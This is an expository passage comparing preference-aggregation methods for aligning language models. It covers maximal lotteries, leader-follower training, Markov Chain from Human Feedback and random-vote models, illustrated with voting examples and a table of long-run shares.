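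A lottery still depends on which responses are available. Adding a near-copy does little harm. If restaurants are interchangeable with food in the Paris example, the two topics split food's 40 percent, and romance and art keep their shares. Leaving an option out is more serious. Without z, the other three options in the four-option legislature form a cycle with equal margins, and the lottery picks w a third of the time. Whoever controls the list of candidates can therefore give w a chance by leaving out z, even though every voter prefers z to w.

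Changing how often raters compare each pair has less effect on a preference model than on a reward model, because a preference model estimates each contest separately. However, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* notes that studies of Nash learning and similar methods tend to take the dataset as given or assume even sampling. If the dataset contained only the three contests on the chairperson's path, the preference model would have to predict the result of z against w without any comparisons of the two.

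### A leader and a follower

Pásztor and colleagues have the two players move in turn. A leader gives a response, then a follower sees it and tries to give one that raters prefer. The leader expects this, so it chooses the response whose worst defeat is smallest, and without a penalty it has no reason to randomize. In the Paris example, it always chooses romance, which gets at least 40 percent against either rival, while art and food can each fall to 30 percent.

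This rule can select a response that loses to every other. Suppose three equal groups rank a, b and c in Condorcet's cycle, and in each group 45 percent of people put a fourth response, d, first and 55 percent put it last. Each of a, b and c loses one contest with 33 percent of the vote. Response d loses all three of its contests but gets 45 percent in each, so the leader chooses d, while the maximal lottery gives it zero probability.

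The follower is useful when a user can reject an answer and ask for another. With Condorcet's three groups, three independent samples from the maximal lottery include a particular user's favorite 70 percent of the time. The follower goes around the cycle, so it always reaches the favorite within three tries.

The follower would do the same in the four-option legislature, where it can reproduce the chairperson's path. Given z, it offers y, and given y, it offers x. Both w and z beat x with 67 percent, so the follower may then offer w. A user who is choosing can stop earlier, but a system that automatically refined each answer three times could start with z and deliver w.

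In tests based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, the leader's responses were about as good as those of a model trained with Nash learning. The preference model used in training preferred the leader's responses 50.3 percent of the time. It preferred the follower's responses to the Nash model's 59 percent of the time and to the leader's 60.5 percent of the time. Asking the Nash model to improve its own answers didn't help, so the follower's training seems to matter. In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the follower did better than the leader on a benchmark of general requests but worse at following precise instructions, with 62 percent accuracy compared with the leader's 72 percent.

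### Random votes and Markov chains

Koriyama and Liang propose another alternative, called Markov Chain from Human Feedback. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state. Here the state is a response, and the chance of moving from response i to response j is

chance of j after i = reference probability of j × exp((share who prefer j to i − 1/2) / β), rescaled to add up to 1

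The method also allows other measures of preference. The trained model's probabilities are the long-run shares of time that the chain spends on each response. These shares always settle, because from any response the chain has some chance of moving to any other that the reference model can produce. The chain itself keeps moving from response to response, going around the cycle when preferences form one.

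When a single score for each response nearly explains the preferences, the Markov chain, Nash learning and a reward based on average preferences give almost the same result. Koriyama and Liang confirmed this in a simulation with 20 artificial responses. They also show that in this case the first two rounds capture most of the effect, so the method would need less computation.

The method resembles Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel's 1984 model of random votes, in which each vote replaces the current option with a random one that beats it. With Euclidean preferences and majority rule, the long-run probabilities settle and are concentrated near the center of the yolk, as described earlier. To see why, suppose that the options lie in a plane, that the current one is 30r from the center, and that every option that beats it is equally likely to come next. All the options closer than 28r beat it, and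 none farther than 32r do. Comparing the areas shows that the next option is farther out at most 16 percent of the time and at least halves the distance more than 21 percent of the time.

The Markov chain for language models has no such result about a center. It draws candidates from the reference model, so a reference model that mostly produces unusual responses can keep the chain among them. The chain can also move to a response that most raters like less than the current one, although this becomes rarer as β falls.

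Neither process reliably avoids an option that every voter likes less than another. For the four-option legislature, with a reference model that gives each option equally often, the long-run shares are:

| Method | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Nash learning, β = 0.1 | 5% | 27% | 35% | 33% |
| Markov chain, β = 0.1 | 13% | 27% | 30% | 30% |
| Markov chain, β close to zero | 14% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
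| Random votes | 15% | 31% | 31% | 23% |

Reducing β removes w from the Nash equilibrium but not from the Markov chain. Whenever the chain is at x, it compares w only with x, and w does as well against x as z does. Nash learning compares each response with the whole mixture, so z always scores higher than w.
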